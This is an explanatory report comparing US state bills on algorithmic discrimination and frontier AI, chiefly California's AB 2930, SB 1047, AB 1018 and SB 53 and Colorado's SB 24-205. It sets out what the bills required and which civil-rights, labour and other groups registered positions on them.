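# Civil-rights groups, algorithmic discrimination bills and frontier AI bills in the United States

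## The two kinds of AI bill and the groups involved

Since 2024, state legislatures in the United States have considered two kinds of bill on artificial intelligence. A discrimination bill regulates software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Its main aim is to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system contributes to unlawful differential treatment of a protected group or an unlawful impact on one. Colorado enacted a discrimination bill, SB 24-205, in May 2024. A frontier bill regulates the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. It aims to prevent catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that a model helped design. New York's RAISE Act is a frontier bill.

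Many civil-rights organisations, and others that campaign against biased algorithms, worked on discrimination bills and took no recorded position on frontier bills. It is hard to judge how far that pattern holds, and why, without knowing what each kind of bill would have required, and of whom. California offers a clean comparison because its legislature considered one of each in the same months of 2024. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 2930, the discrimination bill, and state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the frontier bill. Neither became law. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 1047 in June 2024 and proposed extensive amendments to it.

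### AB 2930: an employer buys a résumé-scoring tool

The 24 June 2024 version of AB 2930, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee in *AB 2930* (2024), applied to "automated decision tools" (called "automated decision systems" in the final text). These were AI systems that make a consequential decision about a person, or are a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on someone's access to things such as work, housing, credit, education, health care or public benefits. A substantial factor is anything in the process that can alter the outcome. The bill as introduced had used the narrower term "controlling factor". A coalition including TechEquity objected that companies could avoid the bill's requirements by having a human rubber-stamp the software's recommendation, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy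 and Consumer Protection reported in *AB 2930* (2024).

If a furniture maker with 60 employees buys a tool that reads résumés and scores each applicant out of 100, then in the bill's terms the software company is the developer and the furniture maker is the deployer.

The developer must write an impact assessment before it offers the tool to anyone, and every year afterwards. The assessment covers the tool's purpose and outputs, the kinds of personal information it processes, the risk of algorithmic discrimination, the developer's measures against that risk, and the evidence that the tool is valid. If the assessment identifies a reasonable risk of discrimination under conditions likely to occur in California, the developer may not offer the tool until it has mitigated the risk. It must also give the furniture maker the results, along with a description of the tool's known limitations and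 the type of data used to build it.

The furniture maker owes an assessment of its own before first use, with an important exemption. It can skip this step if the developer has done its assessment and handed over the documentation, and if the firm uses the tool only as intended and makes no substantial modification. Suppose instead that the firm retrains the tool on its own past hires. That would probably count as a substantial modification, and the firm would then have to set down which personal characteristics the tool measures, how they are relevant to the job, and whether a less discriminatory method would do. (A deployer with fewer than 55 employees escapes this duty, unless its tool affected more than 999 people in the previous calendar year. At 60 employees the furniture maker is just too big.)

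Before the tool scores anyone, the firm must tell each applicant that it uses the tool, explain what the tool is for and which characteristics it assesses and how, and summarize the findings of the latest impact assessment. After the decision, the firm must give the applicant a simple explanation of the main factors, describe the part the tool played, and let the applicant correct wrong data. For example, an applicant might learn that the software misread a date and recorded a false three-year gap in her career. The small-business exemption does not cover these duties in the bill's text, which CalMatters reproduces in *AB 2930* (2024).

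The opt-out is much narrower than the notice. An applicant may ask for an alternative, such as a human reader, only if the decision rests solely on the tool's output, and the firm must agree only if an alternative is technically feasible. An applicant can therefore ask for one if the software rejects everyone who scores below 70 without human review, but not if a manager looks at the scores and then chooses, even if the manager follows them nearly every time.

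If the firm's own assessment identifies a reasonable risk of discrimination, the firm also may not use the tool until it has mitigated that risk. An exempt deployer has no assessment of its own to trigger this ban, so its applicants depend on what the developer found about the tool in general.

Applicants could not sue under AB 2930 either. Its 2023 predecessor, AB 331, had included a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public prosecutor, but AB 2930 left it out. The California Privacy Protection Agency could require a company to hand over an assessment within 30 days and fine it up to $10,000 per violation for withholding it. The state's Civil Rights Department, the Attorney General and local prosecutors could sue, and each violation involving algorithmic discrimination carried a civil penalty of $25,000.

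Companies also had a limited right to cure violations. Under the bill's wording, a company that fixed a violation within 45 days of written notice, and swore that it had done so, could block a claim for an injunction (a court order to stop or to act) but not a claim for the penalty. Applicants kept any rights to sue they already had under civil-rights law.

Amendments in August 2024 removed housing, credit, health care, education and criminal justice from the fields the bill covered, leaving only pay and promotion, hiring and firing, and the automated allocation of tasks. They also removed public agencies from the definition of a deployer, made the Civil Rights Department the only enforcer, and dropped the $10,000 fine. The amendments would have changed little for the furniture maker, but a landlord or bank using a similar tool would have had no duties under the bill.

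### Disparate impact, and where the duties came from

AB 2930's definition of discrimination covered "impacts" as well as differential treatment. Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to the furniture maker, and that the tool has no data on applicants' sex but lowers the scores of applicants with gaps in employment. It passes 60 of the men and only 30 of the women, because more of the women took time out to care for children. A disparate-impact case begins with this kind of evidence, but the gap does not by itself make the practice unlawful, since an employer can usually defend a requirement that the job really needs.

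The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a Reuters report that Amazon had built an experimental hiring tool that learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

Earlier drafts of AB 2930 covered "unjustified" treatment or impacts. Google complained that this created a new category of illegal discrimination that applied only to software, and the June version uses "unlawful" instead. The bill therefore added duties to look for discrimination without changing the legal meaning of discrimination.

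Much of this approach derives from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, non-binding guidance that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022. The Blueprint set out five principles for designing and using automated systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed all of them except data privacy as principles that AB 2930 put into effect. The impact assessment implemented "safe and effective systems". The ban on discriminatory tools implemented "algorithmic discrimination protections", together with an internal compliance programme and a named employee to run it. The notice to applicants implemented "notice and explanation", and the opt-out, in its narrowed form, implemented "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". The committee's Senate counterpart noted that Colorado's new law shared many provisions with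 the bill.

### SB 1047: a company trains a very large model

Both houses passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any "covered model". Before 2027, that meant a model whose training used both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing power. Further training of an existing covered model also counted if it was expensive enough. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the bill applied to models that nobody was yet known to have built.

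If a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a computing cost of $150 million, the duties apply whatever the model is for and begin before training starts.

The company must first protect the model against theft and misuse, and must be able to carry out a full shutdown, which means halting the training run and every copy of the model that the company controls. This duty does not cover copies that other people have downloaded, a point on which developers of open-source models had pressed hard. The company must also write a safety and security protocol that sets out how it will test for dangerous abilities, including those that someone could add by modifying the model later, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The protocol must be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company followed it. The company publishes a redacted copy, and the Attorney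 General may see the full version.

All of this testing concerns "critical harms", which the bill defined closely:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
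- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count.

Before release, the company must assess whether its model could cause or materially enable such a harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remains, it may not release the model. From 1 January 2026 it must also hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer signs an annual statement of compliance. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), the company has 72 hours to tell the Attorney General.

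The power to sue also belonged to the Attorney General. The civil penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one, so the invented company would risk $15 million and then $45 million. This penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a company neglected its protocol without causing such harm or threat, the Attorney General could seek an injunction. The bill gave members of the public no right to sue, but an employee punished for reporting a danger could ask a court for a temporary order.

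SB 1047, like AB 2930, was heavily revised before reaching its final version. The March version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *SB 1047* (2024), set no training-cost threshold for the models it covered. It required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model. The June version dropped that step but kept a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' certifications of compliance, made under penalty of perjury. It also required "reasonable assurance" that a model would pose no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill was amended again on 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

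By the end of August, the bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division, and the reports would go to the Attorney General instead. An ordinary signed statement had replaced the sworn certification, and "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law, had replaced "reasonable assurance". The June version required audits from 2028 and barred developers from then on from releasing a covered model without an accredited auditor's certificate. The final version required yearly audits from 2026 but did not make them a condition of release.

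### How the two bills compare

| | AB 2930 (24 June 2024) | SB 1047 (final text) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers duties | Use: a tool makes, or can alter, a decision about a person | Scale: the computing power and cost of training |
| Who bears them | Developers and deployers, public agencies among them | Developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters |
| Who is protected | Individuals, as members of protected groups | The public at large |
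| When the law acts | Before sale and first use, around each decision, then yearly | Before training, before release, then yearly |
| Who can enforce it | Privacy agency, Civil Rights Department, Attorney General, local prosecutors | Attorney General; employees in cases of retaliation |

The two bills are more alike in design than in subject. Both required companies to examine their own products in advance and hold back any that failed, and both reserved the largest penalties for cases where harm had occurred or, under SB 1047, was imminent. Neither let injured members of the public sue.

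The bills differ mainly in what they count as harm. A model that unfairly rejected every woman who applied for work in California would not, on any natural reading, have caused a "critical harm" under SB 1047, and a résumé scorer that cost $50,000 to build would have fallen far below that bill's threshold. The June version of AB 2930 was no longer limited to tools specifically developed or modified for consequential decisions, so it could have covered a general chatbot once a recruiter used it to rank applicants. A large enough model might then have fallen under both bills, for unrelated reasons. But for an organisation whose clients lose jobs or homes because of software, AB 2930 would have addressed those clients' particular problem, while SB 1047 would have given them only the same protection as everyone else.

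### The organisations

The groups in question fall into five types, and people who write about AI policy often lump them together.

Civil-rights and legal-aid groups represent people who have suffered discrimination, or press for stronger laws against it. Equal Rights Advocates works on sex discrimination in workplaces and schools, and Legal Aid at Work gives free legal help to low-paid workers. Economic-justice groups focus on how money and opportunity are distributed. The Greenlining Institute is named after the opposite of redlining, the old practice of denying loans to Black neighbourhoods, and TechEquity campaigns on the tech industry's effects on housing and labour. Civil-liberties and digital-rights groups, such as ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, defend privacy, free expression and due process, often against the government. Consumer groups, of which Consumer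 Reports is the best known, treat automated decisions like any other product or service. Critical AI research institutes, such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, mainly publish research on the AI industry's power and the harm its products do.

(The organisations that campaign on catastrophic risk are a separate set again. Two of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 1047.)

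Merging the types of group produces statements such as "civil-rights groups backed AB 2930", which is true of some organisations but false of others that a reader might well have in mind. In July 2024, Equal Rights Advocates and the Greenlining Institute supported the bill, while ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were listed as opponents, along with banks and insurers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had argued in April that the bill applied a single set of standards to a problem that depends heavily on context. This objection to the bill's method is quite different from an insurer's complaint that it already has enough rules to follow. Groups of the same type can also disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group like the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported the bill.

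The types of group also differ in how closely frontier bills relate to their work. A rule about who may publish a powerful model concerns the freedom to share software, which is close to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's main work but far from an employment lawyer's daily work. The foundation took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047 in June 2024.

In California, an organisation takes a registered position on a bill by writing to the committee that is hearing it. The committee's staff then list the organisation in their analysis under support, support if amended, oppose unless amended, or oppose. Groups that do not write are not listed. Neither the AI Now Institute nor the Distributed AI Research Institute is on the July list for AB 2930 or the June list for SB 1047, but this is weak evidence of what either thought, since a research institute can influence a bill through its publications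 without sending a letter. A legal-aid group's absence is slightly stronger evidence, at least where the same group wrote in on another bill that summer. Even then, the group may have been indifferent, short of staff, divided, or satisfied that others were dealing with the bill, and the lists do not show which.

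## Positions recorded in California, 2024 to 2026

Thirteen organisations supported AB 2930 when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 2 July 2024. Two weeks earlier an Assembly committee had heard SB 1047, and only one of the thirteen, Economic Security California Action, was among that bill's supporters. Equal Rights Advocates, the Greenlining Institute, Legal Aid at Work and TechEquity all backed the discrimination bill and took no recorded position on the frontier bill. (The California Senate Judiciary Committee printed only twelve lines of supporters, but one line runs together two groups, the Center on Race and Digital Justice and Secure Justice.)

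In 2025 Bauer-Kahan and Wiener each introduced a new bill, which allows a second comparison. AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt to regulate automated decisions, and SB 53 was a much narrower successor to SB 1047. The table gives the positions of the thirteen groups on all four lists and adds seven organisations that fit the pattern poorly. The 2025 positions come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's July analysis, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A dash means that the group is not on the list.

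| Group | AB 2930 (July 2024) | SB 1047 (June 2024) | AB 1018 (July 2025) | SB 53 (Sept 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Support | Co-sponsor | Support | Co-sponsor |
| TechEquity | Support | – | Co-sponsor | Support |
| American Federation of Musicians, Local 7 | Support | – | Support | – |
| California Employment Lawyers Association | Support | – | Support | – |
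| Consumer Reports | Support | – | Support | – |
| East Bay Community Law Center | Support | – | Support | – |
| Equal Rights Advocates | Support | – | Support | – |
| Greenlining Institute | Support | – | Support | – |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Support | – | – | – |
| Center on Race and Digital Justice | Support | – | – | – |
| Legal Aid at Work | Support | – | – | – |
| Rise Economy | Support | – | – | – |
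| Secure Justice | Support | – | – | – |
| SEIU California | – | Support | Co-sponsor | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | – | Support if amended | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | – | – | Support | Support |
| Common Sense Media | – | – | Support | Support |
| Latino Community Foundation | – | Support | – | – |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Oppose | Support if amended | – | – |
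| ACLU California Action | Oppose | – | – | – |

SEIU California, a large service workers' union, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, are not on the July list, but both signed a joint letter in April 2024 offering to support AB 2930 if Bauer-Kahan amended it.

### What a blank can show

A blank does not show why a group is missing, but AB 1018 helps partly because it covered the same subject as AB 2930. Eight of the thirteen groups supported it. The other five, including Legal Aid at Work, are on neither the July list nor the April list in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Legal Aid at Work is unlikely to have lost interest in hiring software within a year, so groups of this kind miss bills in their own field fairly often. But twelve of the thirteen were missing from SB 1047's list and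 eleven from SB 53's, so even with numbers this small, the subject of the bill probably made a difference.

Only six of the 57 supporters listed for AB 1018 in July 2025 were also on SB 53's list of supporters that September: SEIU California, TechEquity, Economic Security California Action, Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Tech Oversight, which appears on the two lists under slightly different names, would be a seventh. The six are unions, economic-justice groups, a privacy group and a children's media group, and none is mainly a civil-rights or legal-aid organisation. SB 53's supporters included a few rights groups that were not on AB 1018's list, such as Rights4Girls, which campaigns against violence towards girls.

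The thirteen groups also made fewer than thirteen separate decisions, since twelve of them had signed the joint letter in April. For SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a joint letter of support from a coalition of labs and start-ups, and most of the bill's 39 listed supporters were AI-safety organisations, start-ups or investors. Each list therefore partly reflects who circulated a letter and to whom. An employment-law group would be missing from the SB 1047 list whether nobody asked it to sign a letter or it read the bill and declined.

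The records also name some groups inconsistently. One co-sponsor of SB 1047 appears as "Economic Security California Action" in the committee's summary and "Economic Security Project Action" in its list of supporters. TechEquity is "Techequity Collaborative" on AB 2930's list and "TechEquity Action" on those for AB 1018 and SB 53. Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice are each listed as supporting SB 53, but they appear to be one organisation. Anyone who searches for a group's exact name will miss some positions and count others twice.

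The recorded positions can also be out of date. SB 1047's list dates from 18 June 2024, before the last three rounds of amendments and the final votes, so it would not include a group that first wrote in August, or to the governor in September. The committee that heard SB 53 warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after amendments the week before. In the July analysis of AB 1018, supporters praise a right to opt out in their letter, but the committee reports two pages later that Bauer-Kahan had agreed to delete that right.

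Some positions do not appear on the committee lists of supporters and opponents. The California Nurses Association told the Senate committee in July 2024 that it would support AB 2930 if amended, and the committee describes the request but lists the association under neither support nor opposition. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute criticised SB 1047 in public, but neither Hanna nor the institute is on that bill's list. TechEquity is not on it either, although the committee's staff set out its AI policy principles as background to the bill, including the principle that developers should have to demonstrate that their tools do no harm.

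### The coalition's terms for AB 2930

The joint letter, dated 3 April 2024, came from fifteen worker, consumer and civil-rights organisations, and Consumer Reports (2024) published it with a reason for each change the groups wanted. The first change concerned the bill's coverage, which as introduced was limited to tools that developers had built and marketed, or modified, to be a "controlling factor" in a decision. The groups wrote that a developer could avoid coverage by disclaiming that purpose in its marketing. They pointed to New York City's hiring law, which has a similar limit. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had found few companies carrying out the audits or making the disclosures it required.

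On enforcement, the groups asked Bauer-Kahan to restore the private right of action from AB 331, arguing that public lawyers did not have the resources to bring all the cases needed to enforce the bill. They also asked her to remove the right to cure, pointing out that the state had brought only one enforcement action under California's privacy law in its first four years, while companies could still cure their violations. They wanted companies to file their impact assessments with the Civil Rights Department, as AB 331 had required, so that the agency that enforces most of the state's discrimination law would get them promptly.

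One request would instead have narrowed the bill by excluding software that manages current employees. The groups argued that this software can harm workers in ways that go beyond discrimination and that a diverse set of other laws applies to it. They wanted lawmakers to write separate rules for it with unions and other experts on workers' rights.

The table compares the main requests with the June version of AB 2930 and with AB 1018 after Bauer-Kahan's concessions in July 2025.

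| Request | AB 2930 (24 June 2024) | AB 1018 (July 2025, with concessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cover tools whose output a human reviews | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after the decision | Yes | Yes, within five days |
| Wider right to opt out | No: fully automated decisions only | No: in the bill until July |
| Independent auditor | No | Developers only, from 2030 |
| Separate rules for managing existing staff | No | No |
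| Private right of action | No | No |
| Removal of the right to cure | Partly: a cure blocked injunctions, not penalties | Yes |
| Assessments filed with the Civil Rights Department | No: privacy agency, on request | No: Attorney General, on request |

The Senate committee reported that recent changes had moved several groups from "support if amended" to support. It did not say which change had persuaded which group, but the letter and the June text together give a fair idea. The groups got most of what they wanted on which tools the bill covered and what a company had to tell applicants, but much less on enforcement. Twelve of the fifteen supported the bill anyway, including the California Employment Lawyers Association, whose members would have been the most likely to bring the lawsuits. The nurses withheld support because the bill still covered tools that employers use on existing staff.

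The August amendments limited the bill to employment. They kept the management of current workers in the bill and removed housing and credit, nearly the reverse of what the coalition had requested. The July list does not show whether Greenlining, which works on lending, would have stayed with a bill that no longer covered lenders. AB 2930 died soon afterward without a vote on the Senate floor.

In their July 2024 letter, the supporters call generative AI and large language models "a new piece of the puzzle" and say that automated decision tools have been in people's lives for a long time. The letter on AB 1018 repeats the sentence almost word for word. On this view, a powerful chatbot is another tool that might score a tenant or a patient. The quoted passages do not address weapons or loss of control. This is consistent with the groups' absence from SB 1047, but it does not show that they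 considered that bill and chose not to get involved.

### ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Of the 26 organisations that opposed AB 2930 in July 2024, 24 were companies, hospital systems, or business and professional associations. The other two were ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

The committee quotes Google and the Consumer Technology Association at length and summarises the complaints of insurers, lenders and health-care companies, but it gives no reasons for either civil-liberties group's position. In April the foundation had argued that one set of standards cannot suit so many different contexts. That gives some indication of its view, although Bauer-Kahan had since rewritten much of the bill. The ACLU's reasons are harder to guess. It may have wanted a stronger bill, given that applicants still could not sue, or it may have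 objected to something else. The banks, insurers and hospitals in the same column mostly asked for exemptions for their own industries.

Neither group registered a position on AB 1018 the following year. On SB 1047, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy were the only organisations listed as "support if amended", and the committee does not include their conditions among the arguments it prints. The foundation's recorded positions were therefore more favourable to the frontier bill than to the discrimination bill, contrary to the general pattern.

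### SB 420, a discrimination bill that its natural allies disliked

State senator Steve Padilla introduced another discrimination bill, SB 420, in February 2025. It included the usual impact assessments, notices and penalties for algorithmic discrimination. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 420 (Padilla)* (2025), lists only one supporter, the Church State Council.

The bill was much weaker than AB 2930. It exempted firms with 50 or fewer employees. A deployer could run a new system for two years before assessing it. It did not have to tell people about the system until the system had made a decision about them, and people could not opt out. A company that fixed a violation within 45 days of notice avoided the lawsuit, even if it had broken the law on purpose, which the committee's staff called a "perverse incentive".

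SEIU California and TechEquity wrote to the committee with objections to SB 420. TechEquity concentrated on the bill's definitions, which covered decisions about "access to" or "approval for" a service. It expected companies to argue that this wording left out performance management, changes to insurance rates and sentencing guidelines. It also objected to several exemptions that Padilla had copied from the European Union's AI Act, which in Europe accompany many other technology rules that California lacked. SEIU thought that the right to cure and the broad protection for trade secrets would make many of the bill's protections hard to use.

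SEIU warned of a "two-tiered standard for discrimination", nearly the same phrase Google had used against AB 2930 a year earlier. Google feared that the law would treat software more harshly than human managers, while SEIU presumably feared the opposite.

Both organisations were co-sponsoring another bill, AB 1018, which had its first hearing two weeks later. This is some reason to discount their letters, but not much, because they had made similar complaints in 2024 about the definitions, notices, right to cure and trade secrets in AB 2930. Neither registered as an opponent of SB 420, so someone reading only the lists of registered positions would conclude that they had nothing to say about it. Similar gaps in the lists for SB 1047 may therefore not mean that a group had no view on that bill.

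SB 420 passed the Senate and then stalled in the Assembly. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as a two-year bill, which the Legislature may take up again in the second year of its session, and shows it awaiting two Assembly committee hearings. The California Senate's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill No. 420* (2026), drafted by June 2026, would have replaced the bill's text on automated decisions with text on property tax.

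### The veto of SB 1047, and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings or critical decisions.

The coalition behind AB 2930 based its approach on the same distinction between use and scale. AB 2930 covered a résumé scorer because of how an employer used it, regardless of what it had cost to train. But the coalition did not offer this as a reason to reject SB 1047, which it did not mention in its April letter. A legislature can regulate by both use and scale, and Economic Security California Action supported bills of both kinds.

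The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, had already made Newsom's point in June 2024, when it wrote that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". A year later the Chamber led the opposition to AB 1018, which dealt only with applications. Someone who objects to a frontier bill on these grounds may therefore not support discrimination bills either, so Newsom's message is weak evidence that he would have signed one.

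After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to implement its recommendations. The bill's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The bill also protects employees who report such dangers.

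SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

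SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. The committee's staff call it "very light-touch", because a company has to explain what it does about catastrophic risk but does not have to meet any particular standard. Late amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

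In their background notes on SB 53, the staff count bias among the risks of frontier models that have already had effects in the real world. The bill does nothing about it, because a biased model does not kill 50 people in one incident. A civil-rights group that read SB 53 for protection against discrimination would have found none. (Why TechEquity and several unions backed it all the same is a separate matter, to do with their wider aims for the industry.)

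Nine organisations opposed SB 53 in 2025 or demanded amendments to it, whereas 66 opposed AB 1018 that July, including hospitals, dentists, the College Board and the chambers of commerce of Rocklin and Roseville. A discrimination bill imposes costs on almost anyone who uses scoring software to choose among people, while a frontier bill imposes them on only a handful of AI developers. This probably explains more than any difference in public support why California enacted SB 53 and left AB 1018 pending. The University of California opposed AB 1018 but supported SB 53, which also plans a public computing cluster that would be based at the university if possible.

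### AB 1018 and what became law in 2026

AB 1018 began as the most ambitious of Bauer-Kahan's three bills. It covered sixteen fields, from jobs and housing to insurance, utilities and elections. It required a developer to evaluate its system for each use it approved and to document the system's likely accuracy, whether it was likely to produce disparate impacts, whether those impacts were necessary, and whether there was an alternative. An independent auditor would then check the developer's work.

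The April 2025 version would have required the furniture maker with the résumé tool to let applicants opt out, even if a manager made the final choice. A rejected applicant would have received a written explanation within five days and then had 30 days to correct her data or appeal. If the correction would have changed the result, the firm would have had another 30 days to fix it. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that this was always possible, for instance when someone else already had the job. A deployer whose system affected 6,000 or more people in three years would also have needed its own audit.

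In July 2025, at the request of the Chamber's coalition, Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the opt-out, replace the personal notice before a decision with a general one, drop the audits of deployers and postpone those of developers until 2030. She also exempted financial companies that build and use their own lending tools from one section of the bill. The bill already had no private right of action, and the Chamber had thanked her for leaving it out.

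SEIU California and TechEquity continued to sponsor AB 1018 after it lost its opt-out. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), which covers the version of 5 September, still lists them as the bill's source. A few months earlier, they had criticised SB 420 for offering people too little notice and too few meaningful rights. Perhaps they judged that what remained of AB 1018 was still better than SB 420.

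The concessions did not win over enough opponents. On the last day of the 2025 session, Bauer-Kahan turned AB 1018 into a two-year bill to allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, CalMatters (2025) reported. Wiener made the formal request to shelve it, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. He had voted for AB 1018 in committee that July, so his request was not a sign of conflict between supporters of the two kinds of bill.

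AB 1018 came back in a reduced form on 21 August 2026. The Orange County Business Council told its members in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) that the new amendments would "substantially narrow" the bill. The council was a registered opponent of the earlier version, so it had little reason to exaggerate the change. The Senate amended the bill again on 28 August, and it was ready for a final vote two days later. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) shows no such vote as of 1 September, a day after the deadline for passing ordinary bills in that session. If that record is complete, AB 1018 died on the Senate floor, as AB 2930 had two years earlier.

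Newsom did sign a narrower bill, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). It was one of a group of workplace laws that limit how employers may use AI to fire, override or watch their workers. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, treats the outcome as largely a victory for the unions.

SB 947 forbids employers to discipline or fire a worker based solely on the output of an automated decision system. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found no such ban in any other state. An employer that relies mainly on the system's output must have a person corroborate it, tell the worker about it and, on request, describe the data behind it. SB 947 also bars employers from using these systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and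 then acting against them.

In April 2024, the coalition asked for separate rules on managing existing staff. California now has some, but it has not adopted the broader protection that the coalition wanted alongside them. A furniture maker, for example, can no longer fire a carpenter based solely on software output, but the ban does not cover applicants rejected by the company's résumé tool.

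## Colorado's discrimination law and its defenders

Colorado took little more than five weeks to enact the kind of law that Bauer-Kahan tried to pass in California with three bills. State senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. It never took effect. The legislature postponed it in 2025 and in May 2026 replaced it with a weaker act, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. The groups that supported the original law had to defend it for two years, so Colorado's records show more clearly than California's what they wanted and what they would accept.

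### What SB 24-205 required

The law covered "high-risk" systems, broadly the same kind of decision software as AB 2930. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination, much as AB 2930 did, as unlawful differential treatment or impact. A company that completed a list of steps earned a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume it had taken reasonable care unless the Attorney General showed otherwise.

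The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary, lists the duties the law would have placed on both companies. The company that built the furniture maker's résumé tool would have had to give the firm the documentation needed for an impact assessment, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the tool had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the Attorney General and the firms using it. The furniture maker would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the tool, review it every year, and report any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it. It would also have had to tell applicants about the tool, let them correct wrong data, and let rejected applicants appeal to a human if technically feasible.

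California's AB 2930 was stricter than Colorado's law on one central point. It would have barred a company from using or selling a tool until the company had mitigated any reasonable risk of discrimination that its assessment found, whereas Colorado required only reasonable care. But Colorado's right to appeal covered more decisions than AB 2930's opt-out, which applied only to fully automated ones. Colorado also required companies to report discrimination on their own initiative, while AB 2930 would have required them to hand over assessments on request.

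Only the Attorney General could enforce the Colorado law, whereas the June 2024 version of AB 2930 allowed several enforcers. The Colorado law gave companies an affirmative defence if they followed a recognised risk-management framework and took specified measures to find and correct violations. It also treated many banks and insurers as compliant if they were subject to certain other rules.

### Who supported it in 2024

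The bill came from legislators. Connecticut state senator James Maroney formed a multistate group of lawmakers to work on AI, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* credits the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, with organising a workgroup of about 30 state lawmakers from which the bill emerged. In the week of the bill's first hearing, Rodriguez rewrote much of it to match a Connecticut bill that IBM and Microsoft supported, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

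At that hearing, on 24 April, a group of students spoke in favour. Everyone else asked the senators to amend the bill or reject it. The ACLU of Colorado wanted amendments. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, opposed the bill as too weak. Its lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, objected that the bill relied on companies to report on themselves, defined its terms too loosely to enforce, and gave developers the benefit of the rebuttable presumption.

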